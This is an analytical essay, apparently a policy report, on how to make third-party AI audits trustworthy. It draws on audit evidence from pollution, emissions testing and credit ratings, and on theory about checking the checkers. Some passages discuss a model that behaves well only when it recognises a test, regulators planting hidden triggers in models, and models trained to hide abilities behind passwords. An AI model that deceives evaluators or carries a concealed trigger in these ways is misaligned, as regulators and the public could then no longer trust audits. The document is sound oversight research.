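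| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, and the repeat readings did not. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. The repeat readings also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure, even when an honest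 measurement would have made the plant look better.

These figures imply that auditors chosen by the plants reported about two-thirds of illegal readings as legal, compared with about one in seven under the reformed system. In the regulator's calculation for the 100-task test, e would be about 0.65 at the first rate and about 0.14 at the second.

Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported differently depending on who had hired them. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. Differences in qualifications or rules can't explain this, because each firm had the same qualifications and followed the same rules in both groups.

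Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

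### Which changes mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would have worked alone. Plants that could still pick their auditors could look for lenient ones, even if a central fund paid the fee. An auditor could take the higher fee and still make up the readings if nobody repeated them.

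The accuracy bonus began a year later. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, as it would if auditors had stopped understating their readings. This evidence about the bonus is weaker than the main comparison, since something else might have changed at the same time. The researchers also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants outside the reform after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients among those plants.

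The comparison within firms rules out the explanations that better firms had joined the reformed system or that the extra income alone had made firms more careful. The trial supports a package that included frequent checks on the auditors, so it would be a mistake to cite it, for example in a proposal for a common fund for AI auditors, as proof that central payment alone works. Even with the whole package in place, auditors reported too many readings just under the limit.

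### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a reading, the professionals discussed in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) don't know that a conflict of interest has compromised them. The paper calls this process moral seduction.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly resolve. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. No money depended on the answer, and the auditors had reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned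 "Auditor independence and bias", and all the auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a criminal conviction. The effect was modest, though, and a similar difference in the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. Afterwards they privately estimated the company's value for the experimenters, and earned extra money if their estimate was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In a third experiment, advisers again underestimated their own bias. More than half bet that their estimates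 were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only a quarter were.

The advisers' pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. Even those on a flat fee favoured the person they worked for. The experiment had fewer than 20 advisers on each pay scheme, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Advising one side of a sale is also a more partisan job than auditing. Still, the results suggest that an auditor might favour a developer even if the fee could not depend on the outcome.

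This sort of bias requires an ambiguous question. It can affect an auditor's judgment of whether a better prompt would have improved the model's performance much more than it can affect a count of solved tasks in a server log. Repeat measurements helped in Gujarat because there was a right answer to compare with the auditor's.

Having someone else pay may just change the direction of the auditor's bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that people rating companies for investors favoured ratings that suited their client's position, although less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An AI auditor working for an insurer or a campaign group might be similarly biased towards its client.

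### When clients can go elsewhere

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for a fee the government sets. A garage that fails a car may lose the car owner's repair business, which is worth far more than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

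In 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages, each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in a car's chance of passing, after adjusting for its model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, that rise amounts to roughly one more car passing for every 100 that should have failed.

The garages' locations were not random, but two comparisons suggest that competition raised pass rates. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when rivals were nearby. The effect also almost disappeared for cars built from 2001 onwards, on which cheating was harder. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's diagnostic computer before the test reads them, but this also resets the computer's self-checks. The rules allowed older cars to take the test with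 two self-checks incomplete, but newer cars with only one.

This is good evidence for strict procedures. Garages had similar commercial reasons to please the owners of both kinds of car, but a slightly stricter rule made this much harder. But the rule could not ensure that they tested the right car. In Atlanta, testers passed 1,400 faulty vehicles in five months by taking the readings from clean cars instead. Similarly, a developer could give the auditor a weaker model than the one it planned to release.

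Audits of factory working conditions show a smaller effect of payment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing company and compared audits of the same factory. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations (about 5.9 instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid than when the company buying its goods did. They reported 4% fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before. Teams that included women reported 6% or 7% more than all-male teams, so the choice of auditor mattered about as much as who paid. The study had no repeat inspections to check which reports were right, and it did not assign payers at random.

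A small average difference can also conceal serious omissions, because a count of the violations in final reports doesn't distinguish leaving out a minor breach from leaving out a locked exit. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of them. Human Rights Watch reports that auditors described being asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones by word of mouth or in separate emails.

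### Contrary evidence from credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

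But a higher rating may be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same changes and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner, relative to agencies paid by investors. Bonsall attributes this to the additional confidential information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings were lower partly because the agency had less information.

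The same trade-off could arise in AI. A developer may let an auditor it hires examine a model's internals and unpublished test results, while an outsider it does not pay can only send prompts. The hired auditor might be more biased but still produce the more accurate report. This is a good reason to guarantee the same access to auditors whom the developer does not pay. It does not justify ignoring the payments, because Bonsall's result concerns ordinary corporate bonds, whose later defaults showed investors which ratings had been wrong.

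Agencies did worse with collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt divided into layers of different risk. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 of these bundles issued between 1997 and 2007. The layers with the highest rating were on average 12.1% larger than a rating agency's own model implied. The model's output was also more accurate than the ratings the agency gave, so investors would have been better off if the agency had followed its own procedure.

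Lucas (2023) accepts that agencies inflate their ratings because issuers can shop around for the highest one, but argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that critics are wrong to expect ratings to become accurate if issuers stop paying for them.

### Reputation and liability

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* notes that several studies have found that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. It also sets out the argument that a rating agency's business depends on being believed, so no single fee is worth a scandal. This is also the usual defence of auditors paid by the firms they audit. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* presents a theory in which reputation keeps ratings sound whether issuers or investors pay. It puts more of the blame for distorted ratings on financial rules that depend on ratings. If that is right,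 a law that made an AI model's release conditional on an audit could create a similar demand for passes, regardless of who paid for it.

Reputation gives auditors a reason to be accurate only if somebody finds out which auditors are accurate and rewards them. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a better reputation could charge more. But the regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed most of them only as a formality, which gave auditors little reason to be accurate. The researchers think reputation should work better where there are few auditors, but they add that even in very concentrated markets in the United States, reports have not stayed reliable without oversight.

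Legal penalties have a similar weakness, since an auditor has little to fear if nobody repeats the work. Gujarat could already withdraw an auditor's certification for false reports. In 2010, New York revoked the licences of 66 testing garages and suspended 109 more, yet Bennett and colleagues found that competition made garages more lenient over a period that included that year. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman add that penalties can't make people correct a bias they don't know they have, and that the client is close at hand while punishment is uncertain and far off. Liability should therefore be better at deterring auditors from claiming to have run tests they skipped than from sincerely accepting weak arguments.

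### What carries over to AI

Direct evidence about AI auditors is thin. No published study seems to have compared AI safety results according to who paid for them, or to have repeated a random sample of paid audits as the Gujarat researchers did. Effect sizes in other industries vary too much to supply a value of e for AI, but the regulator can be more confident that bias gets worse when the client chooses the auditor, when the rules leave room for a favourable answer, and when nobody checks the result.

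A fixed test such as the 100 tasks would be easier to repeat than a pollution reading. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team could run the same version of a model on the same tasks. Repeating the test would expose an auditor who had invented the score or quietly dropped some tasks, but not a poor prompt that both teams had to use. It would help much less with an audit of a developer's whole safety argument.

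The Gujarat auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its pollution controls only on the day of the visit. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test poses the same problem. The colleges' staff could turn up at a plant unannounced, but an AI auditor usually needs the developer to arrange access. The auditor could test a released product through ordinary customer accounts, though these wouldn't give it access to an unreleased model or one without its safety filters.

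Real outcomes would also be a weaker check than bond defaults, since people seldom find out what an audited model could have done. With hundreds of plants, researchers could spot a suspicious cluster of readings just under the limit, but there are so few AI developers that a regulator might see only ten audits a year, and it would learn little from two scores just under a threshold. Random assignment also requires several auditors who can do the same job. Training more auditors would help, but if developers could still choose among them, competition might make the auditors more lenient. In New York, new garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones, but their pass rates rose faster as rivals increased.

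Repeating a random share of audits may be the most useful idea to borrow from Gujarat, but the regulator would then have to trust whoever repeated them. The engineering colleges that repeated audits in the Gujarat trial could not carry out the original ones, so they were not competing for that work. Duflo and colleagues still warn that the improvement might fade over time if college staff began to collude with the auditors they were checking.

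## Who audits the auditor, and where does the checking stop?

Every kind of check requires trusting the checker, just as the repeat audits in Gujarat required trusting the engineering colleges that did them. Suppose an auditor reports that a model solved 14 of 100 tasks, a second firm confirms that the auditor followed the agreed steps, and a government inspector confirms that the second firm did its work properly. Each confirmation is another report, so a regulator that believes no report until someone else has checked its author will also need a check on the inspector, and so on, in what is known here as the audit regress.

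A chain of checks can go on in only three ways:

1. It never ends, because every checker has a further checker.
2. It forms a circle, because someone earlier in the chain checks the last checker.
3. It stops at something the relying party accepts without a further check.

A chain of auditors, like a chain of reasons, can go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop somewhere. Ancient sceptics argued that none of these options could justify a belief. In practice, no country has an endless supply of inspectors, so working audit systems use circles and stopping points, some much better than others. A regulator might stop at an official whom voters can remove, a person with a long record of refusing favours, or a test it can watch for itself.

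### Behaviour and belief

The audit regress combines a problem of enforcement with a problem of justification. The enforcement problem is how to make the auditor, and then the auditor's inspector, do the work and tell the truth. The justification problem is what entitles the regulator to believe the report.

Keeping an auditor honest is a separate problem from giving a regulator reason to believe the auditor's report. An auditor with a strong conscience may need no enforcement, but a regulator that knows nothing about the auditor's conscience still has no reason to believe the report. If the regulator reruns the 100 tasks and also gets 14, it has good reason to believe the finding, even if the auditor invented the number and happened to be right.

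In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher O'Neill similarly distinguishes between giving professionals a reason to behave well and giving the public evidence about whom to trust. Systems of accountability do both, but she warns that the evidence needed for one purpose may not suit the other. Secret inspections could frighten AI auditors into working carefully, but readers would learn little unless the inspectors published their results. Letting claims stand until someone properly challenges them has the opposite limitation, since it can end a demand for reasons without giving any auditor a reason to run the test.

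### Trust at the end of the chain

Auditing scholars have long accepted that auditors must take some things for granted. In *The Philosophy of Auditing* (1961), Robert Mautz and Hussein Sharaf listed eight "tentative postulates" on which auditing depends, including that auditors can verify financial information and that they have no necessary conflict of interest with the company's management. If auditors had to assume that managers were always trying to deceive them, they could not accept any document or explanation without checking it separately. Someone auditing an AI model makes a similar assumption when they take the developer's word that the model supplied is the one due for release.

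Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing moves the need for trust from the people who do the work to the people who check them, rather than removing it. A regulator that hires an AI auditor because it distrusts the developer must then trust the auditor.

*The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) explains why the new position may be no safer. People hire agents, such as fund managers and doctors, because they lack the time, access or expertise to do a job themselves. They rely on "guardians of trust", including auditors, inspectors, licensing boards and insurers, to control those agents. But the guardians are agents too. They know more than the people they protect, they need discretion to do their work, and few outsiders can watch them. Shapiro's answer to the question of who guards the guardians is "Trust does." When guardians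 fail, societies tend to add another layer of guardians, who must also be trusted.

Insurance, which some would rely on instead of independent AI auditors, has the same problem, because the policyholder must trust that the insurer will be able and willing to pay years later. Shapiro describes swindlers who reassured investors with guarantees from insurance companies that had no assets and that the swindlers often ran themselves.

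In published excerpts from her Reith Lectures, *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) likewise argues that measures to stop people betraying trust must themselves rest on trust, because all guarantees are incomplete: "At some point we just have to trust." She also argues that more checking can make matters worse by leading professionals to pursue whatever is easy to measure. Her evidence includes schools that choose easier exams and hospitals that treat patients in an order that shortens waiting lists. An AI auditor whose inspectors counted completed forms might similarly spend its time completing forms instead of improving its prompts.

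O'Neill is less convincing when she points out that people reported less trust in professionals during the decades when accountability increased. Many other things changed over that time, and she argues in the same lectures that opinion polls are poor evidence of whom people actually trust.

We have to trust somebody eventually, but some stopping points are better than others. O'Neill recommends placing trust where people can question a source and run some checks on it. She wants professionals to account for their work to people with enough time and experience to judge it. By these standards, a small expert team that can question an AI auditor and rerun some tasks is better than several layers of officials who only read one another's summaries.

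### Hurwicz's circle

Economists have tried to find arrangements that work even if nobody in them is especially honest. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) starts from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz observes that if every guard needs another guard, enforcement seems to require infinitely many.

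One of his replies is a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. In AI auditing, firm A could audit the models, firm B could repeat a sample of A's audits, firm C could inspect B's work, and A could review C's inspections, so three firms would be enough for each to have a checker.

Hurwicz's circle works on the condition that watching the guards makes them truthful, which is most of what a sceptic would want him to prove. The circle could sustain either diligence or carelessness. Each of the three firms has a reason to be careful if it expects the others to be diligent, but gains little by being the first to complain if it expects them to approve everything unread.

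Monitors in Hurwicz's circle could also collude because, as Strulovici (2021) points out in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, they have indirect control over their own monitors. Firm B might go easy on A because A will audit C, and C will audit B. Strulovici adds that in practice people rarely monitor those who monitor them, even indirectly.

When three audit firms review one another, their approvals give an outsider little reason to trust them, because three lazy firms would approve one another just as three honest ones would. Counting those approvals as evidence is like checking a fuel gauge against its own readings.

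Besides the circle, Hurwicz relies on people he calls "intervenors", who he thinks have the ethical standards to reject corruption and the power to discourage it in others. He also relies on elections. Even corrupt supervisors have a selfish reason to control corrupt inspectors if voters can remove the supervisors from office. Ambition may check corruption without elections. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials mounted a sting operation that also advanced their careers.

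These are all stopping points of the third kind, and Hurwicz supports them with what he calls "casual empiricism". He shows that corruption is not inevitable, but he does not show that any particular guardians will be honest. Voters are also a distant check on an AI audit. They might punish a government whose regulator approved a disastrous model, but they are unlikely to notice a poor audit of a model that has not yet caused harm.

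### Paying the auditor to find a planted fault

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) proposes a way to make a monitor work honestly without hiring a second one. In its example, Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills, because she is too busy to do it herself. If she pays Bob extra for reporting a mismatch, or extra for reporting none, he will give whichever report pays more without counting the money. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

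In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to find out which answer will earn his wage.

Organisations already use similar methods. American airport security staff have had images of bombs added to their X-ray screens, and investigators have tried to smuggle weapons past them. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into the work of its image checkers.

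In AI auditing, the regulator could play Ann's part. Suppose it pays an auditor to search models for hidden triggers, which are phrases that make a model abandon its safeguards. A proper search costs the auditor $40,000. Before one audit in five, chosen at random, the regulator has a copy of the model retrained to contain a trigger and gives the auditor that copy instead of the original. Only the regulator knows which copies it has altered.

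The regulator pays $75,000 for a correct report of "no trigger", $300,000 for a correct report of a trigger, and nothing for a wrong report. We assume for now that the models contain no other triggers and that a proper search always finds a planted one.

| What the auditor does | Pay if nothing is planted (4 in 5) | Pay if a trigger is planted (1 in 5) | Average pay | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
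| Searches and reports honestly | $75,000 | $300,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Reports "no trigger" without searching | $75,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Reports a trigger without searching | $0 | $300,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

An auditor that cares only about money will search. A flat fee of $120,000 would cost the regulator the same on average, but the auditor would keep $120,000 if it did nothing and only $80,000 if it searched.

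The auditor has to be paid more for the rarer correct answer. If both correct answers earned $75,000, an auditor that always wrote "no trigger" would make $60,000 on average, while an honest one would make only $35,000. Equal payments would have to exceed $200,000 to make searching worthwhile, because the search changes the result in only one audit out of five. Rahman's payments follow the same pattern as the table but leave the auditor indifferent between working and guessing; here they would be $50,000 and $200,000. With the table's larger payments, the auditor earns more by working than by guessing.

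They also provide some protection against favours from the developer. Suppose every report of "no trigger" also brought the auditor $90,000 in future business. An honest auditor would make $152,000 on average, slightly more than the $150,000 made by one that always wrote "no trigger". Honesty would no longer pay better if the future business were worth more than $100,000.

The contract affects the auditor's behaviour from the first audit, before the regulator has any results, whereas measuring the auditor's error rate with blind tests takes dozens of disguised models.

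### When the contract works

The auditor must not be able to tell a planted trigger from a real one. Suppose one unaltered model in ten has a real trigger that the regulator doesn't know about. If the auditor finds a trigger, there is then a 71% chance that it was planted. Reporting it is worth about $214,000 on average and hiding it about $21,000, so the auditor will report it. But if the auditor can tell that the trigger is real, it earns nothing under the contract for reporting it and $75,000 for hiding it.

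The regulator can correct this by paying for any trigger the auditor can demonstrate. Once the auditor names a trigger phrase, the regulator can type it in and see what happens. The regulator would then need the planted triggers only to make the auditor search.

The search must also find more than two-thirds of planted triggers, because with the payments in the table, an auditor would otherwise earn as much by guessing. But a regulator that planted only easy triggers could meet this condition without learning whether the auditor could find a difficult one. In password experiments, researchers have trained models to hide an ability, so planting such faults is feasible, but faults that arise by accident in training may look quite different.

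This difference matters for Rahman's theoretical answer to the regress. He defines an undetectable departure from the monitor's instructions as one that leaves the chances of every report the same, whatever anyone else does, so the monitor still provides the same information. If Bob finds a quicker way of counting that gives the same answers on every kind of night, Ann loses nothing. There could be an undetectable departure from that departure, and so on. But Rahman shows that if everyone has only a finite number of choices, the monitor must have some informative way of behaving from which no undetectable departure is profitable.

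More exactly, he proves that a set of instructions can be enforced as closely as desired, whatever people's preferences, if and only if at least occasional monitoring can detect every way of disobeying them. Nobody has to be able to detect every way the monitor could disobey, so the regress ends within the model. But an AI auditor could learn to recognise the regulator's method of planting triggers and search only for triggers planted that way. It would then report planted faults perfectly, even if its reports on real faults were useless. The regulator could detect this only if it knew how to create faults like the real ones.

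The payments may also become impractically large. If the regulator planted a trigger in one audit in 100 instead of one in five, the same formula would require a $6 million payment for finding it. Rahman's closest approach to perfect enforcement, in which the principal almost never arranges a deviation, requires unlimited payments. If payments are capped, the regulator has to plant faults more often and pay to audit the altered models. With about ten audits a year, one in five would mean two altered models, which seems affordable compared with the cost of the audits.

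Finally, the party that plants the faults must be able to commit to the payments and must not be the party being examined. In Rahman's version with a worker and a monitor, the scheme fails if the worker is also the principal, because he would avoid paying the monitor by disobeying his own secret instructions. A developer that hired its own auditor and planted its own faults would have a similar conflict, because it could save $300,000 by supplying a clean model when it was supposed to supply an altered one.

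The checking here stops at the regulator, which knows the right answer because it planted the fault. Nobody checks whether the regulator plants realistic faults, keeps them secret or pays as promised.

### Collusion along the chain

Rahman admits that his contracts do not prevent collusion. The worker could tell the monitor what instructions he had received, and neither would then have to make any effort. In the AI example, the developer's engineers might have to help load the altered model, and one of them could warn the auditor. The warning would be worth paying for because it would save the auditor a $40,000 search. Rahman offers a version of his payments that discourages the worker from giving the secret away, but this version cannot stop the monitor from buying the secret. Strulovici also notes the danger of corruption between the principal and the person being monitored. A regulator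 too close to a developer could plant only faults that were easy to find.

The obvious response is to add another monitor, but this may not help either. Strulovici studies an endless chain in which each monitor investigates the one before. The monitors care only about money, investigations cost something and sometimes miss wrongdoing, and any two neighbours can make a private deal. The argument proceeds in steps:

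1. Suppose a monitor discovers that the previous one made a false accusation. If the culprit faces a fine of $200,000 and the discoverer would get a reward of $150,000, both gain from a bribe of $175,000. The reward for exposing someone must therefore be at least as large as the fine.
2. A large reward tempts the discoverer to make up an accusation without investigating. To prevent this, the discoverer must face a still larger fine, because the next monitor will sometimes fail to notice the invention.
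3. The next monitor's reward must be at least as large as that new fine, and so on along the chain.

The rewards must therefore keep growing. If they are capped, honest investigation must fail somewhere, and the failure spreads back to earlier monitors. A monitor that is not really investigated can make accusations without doing the work, so the monitor it checks does not risk being exposed by a real investigation either.

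With an investigation cost of $40,000, an 80% chance of detecting wrongdoing and a limit of $1 million, Strulovici's formula requires rewards to rise by only about 0.8% at each level. Starting from $40,000, they would pass the limit after about 400 levels. No one would build a chain that long, but nobody checks the last monitor in a shorter one, so purely selfish monitors would fail there sooner.

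The result assumes people have no ethical motives, so a single monitor known to refuse bribes would change it. Strulovici also suggests that several monitors at each level might make collusion harder. In the main model, the investigation ends when a monitor reports finding nothing. When Strulovici allows the next monitor to investigate such reports too, the proof covers only cases in which an investigation has less than a 50% chance of detecting wrongdoing. A second team that can rerun an AI test exactly might have a better chance than that. The theorem therefore does not show that every chain of AI auditors would be corrupt, but it is a good reason not to assume that another layer of oversight will fix a corrupt one.

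### Evidence that repeated checks do not use up

The prospects are better for facts that people can check repeatedly. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) begins with an athlete who has given two blood samples. One laboratory tests the first sample and finds signs of doping, and a second laboratory tests the other. Nobody can contradict the second laboratory, because no blood remains, so if it is selfish it will report whatever suits it. The first laboratory can foresee that the second report will not depend on the truth, so it has no reason to be truthful either.

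A larger supply of samples does not help. Even with 1,000, everyone knows that checking would eventually use them up, and the same reasoning applies to each sample, from the last back to the first. Strulovici calls this shrinking supply of evidence "information attrition."

A mathematical proof, by contrast, remains available however many people read it. Strulovici shows that in such cases selfish investigators can have enough reason to tell the truth. The system must reward investigators when later findings support their reports and punish them when later findings contradict them, with larger rewards and punishments for more surprising reports. No investigator is known to be the last, so each has to consider what the next might find.

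Like a proof, an AI model can be checked again if someone keeps an exact copy, whereas testing uses up a blood sample. A regulator could require the developer to store the audited version along with the prompts, tools and logs. The regulator could also withhold part of the auditor's fee until another team had rerun the test or the time for a possible rerun had passed. An auditor that invented the score of 14 would then risk being exposed by a rerun.

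An audit cannot always be repeated. Secret tasks lose their value once the developer has seen them, and the developer may withdraw access or switch off the computers needed to run an old model. If the only remaining copy is on the developer's own machines, a second team repeating the audit has to trust that it is the same model. Knowing that an audit may be repeated also gives auditors a reason to report the finding correctly, but not to choose a better test.

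### Public inspection of audit firms

American accounting has tried both mutual review among auditors and a final outside inspector. Before 2002, large accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review around the end of 2001, just as the collapse of Andersen's client Enron was drawing attention to Andersen's audits. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms. It examines a selection of audits every year at firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and at least once every three years at smaller ones.

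There is reasonable evidence that inspection improves audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments refused to let American inspectors in, so only some of these companies' auditors faced inspection. Those auditors more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients appeared to manipulate profits less. Countries that admitted the inspectors may have differed in other ways, and none of these measures shows directly whether an audit was right. But together they suggest that auditors became stricter when their work might be inspected.

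Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after the inspections began, as they would if investors found the figures more believable. Together with Lamoreaux's result, this suggests that inspection had some effect on both enforcement and investors' confidence, though it doesn't prove that the greater confidence was justified.

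The inspectors then needed oversight too. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB employees leaked to KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff reviewed and altered some of the records before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, the SEC fined the firm $50 million. Rahman's contract cannot prevent this kind of collusion either, since both methods depend on the auditor not knowing which jobs will be checked.

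The SEC discovered the scheme only after KPMG reported it, but the SEC has authority over the PCAOB, including the power to appoint its members and approve its budget. The SEC answers to Congress, and Congress answers to voters. The chain of oversight therefore ends where Hurwicz thought it could, with people who can remove officials but cannot judge an individual audit. Readers also see only part of what the inspectors find, because by law the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm corrects the problems within a year.

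Staff at an inspectorate for AI auditors could rerun a test as well as read the records, which would give it an advantage over the PCAOB. But it would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the auditors and developers. The KPMG leak began with people who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG, a firm it inspected.

### Accreditation bodies that review one another

In many industries, the bodies that accredit laboratories and certifiers also assess one another. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. Experts from other countries' accreditation bodies assess the national body, and its staff help assess the others. If a body passes, the others treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own.

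The reviewers have some reason to be strict, because a country that accepts foreign test results will suffer if the laboratories behind them are incompetent. They also have a reason to be lenient, since the body they criticise may soon help to assess theirs, and excluding a country's accreditation body could disrupt its trade. European Union law removes one source of pressure by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body and forbidding these bodies to compete with one another. An AI auditor in such a system could not shop around in its own country for the most lenient accreditor.

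This circle is better than one of three audit firms because it has many members, so two that wanted to exchange favours would have to get them past the rest, and because governments outside it can withdraw their recognition. But its members mostly check competence and procedures, several steps away from any particular result. An accreditor might confirm that an AI auditor had qualified staff, a sound method for recording its prompts and a policy on conflicts of interest. The auditor could still make a poor effort on a particular model, and the foreign experts who assessed the accreditor would never know.

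### What a distrustful reader still has to accept

All of these arrangements leave something unchecked, though not the same thing.

| Arrangement | How the regress ends | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms that check one another | A circle | Whether all three have become lax or are exchanging favours |
| Planted faults | It stops at the regulator | Whether the planted faults resemble real ones, and whether the secret is safe |
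| A stored model that anyone authorised can retest | A chain with no known last check | Whether the test was a good one, and whether the stored copy is the right model |
| Public inspection | It stops at elected politicians and voters | Whether the inspectors judged a particular audit correctly |
| Mutual review by accreditation bodies | A circle, with governments outside it | The effort the auditor made on a particular model |

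Someone who distrusts everyone involved may reasonably reject an audit's result even if the auditor was honest. Strulovici describes "cynical" citizens, who think investigators don't care about the truth. When the evidence can run out, two such citizens can rationally keep opposite views of a corruption case after reading the same official reports. A secret contract that made an AI auditor perfectly honest would not change their minds, because they would not know about it.

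The regulator could publish the terms of a planted-fault contract in advance, and afterwards reveal which models it had altered and what the auditor had reported. To show that it had not invented the faults later, it could leave a sealed description of each one with an outside body before the audit began. Readers could see the auditor's incentives as soon as the terms were published, but the auditor's record would take much longer to become useful. If the regulator planted two faults a year and the auditor found all ten in five years, that would show with 95% confidence only that the auditor missed fewer than about 26% of faults of that kind.

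## Can the evidence be made checkable without trusting the auditor?

The regulator would need years of planted faults to learn much about an auditor's honesty. It could instead ask for evidence it can check no matter who ran the test. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade such evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have altered it unnoticed. An AI system's own account of what it did gets 0, because the system could have made it up. Logs kept by the company that runs the system get 1, and signed records lodged with an outside witness get 2. Records from attested hardware or backed by a cryptographic proof get 3.

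### Published logs and repeated tests

The simplest evidence in the 100-task case is a published log of every prompt, reply and command. A reader can recount the 14 successes and see whether the auditor dropped any tasks. Publishing the log takes almost no effort, but the reader has to trust whoever kept it, since that person could have deleted a success before it was published.

Repeating the test reduces the need for this trust, but it costs about as much as the original run, and only a team with access to the model can do it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes repeating a benchmark on a closed commercial model as costly or impossible for the model's users.

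Even a team running the same model will rarely get identical output. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that the arithmetic AI models normally use gives slightly different results depending on the software, how many requests the computer handles together, and the order in which it adds numbers. These small differences can change a word early in an answer, which can then change everything after it.

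Repeating an evaluation is a statistical check, because a model's score can vary between runs. For example, a model that always solves 10 tasks and has a 10% chance of solving each of another 40 would score between 11 and 17 in about 94% of its runs. A repeat would probably expose an auditor who reported 14 for a model that usually scores 25, but not one who left out one or two successes.

### Signed and witnessed records

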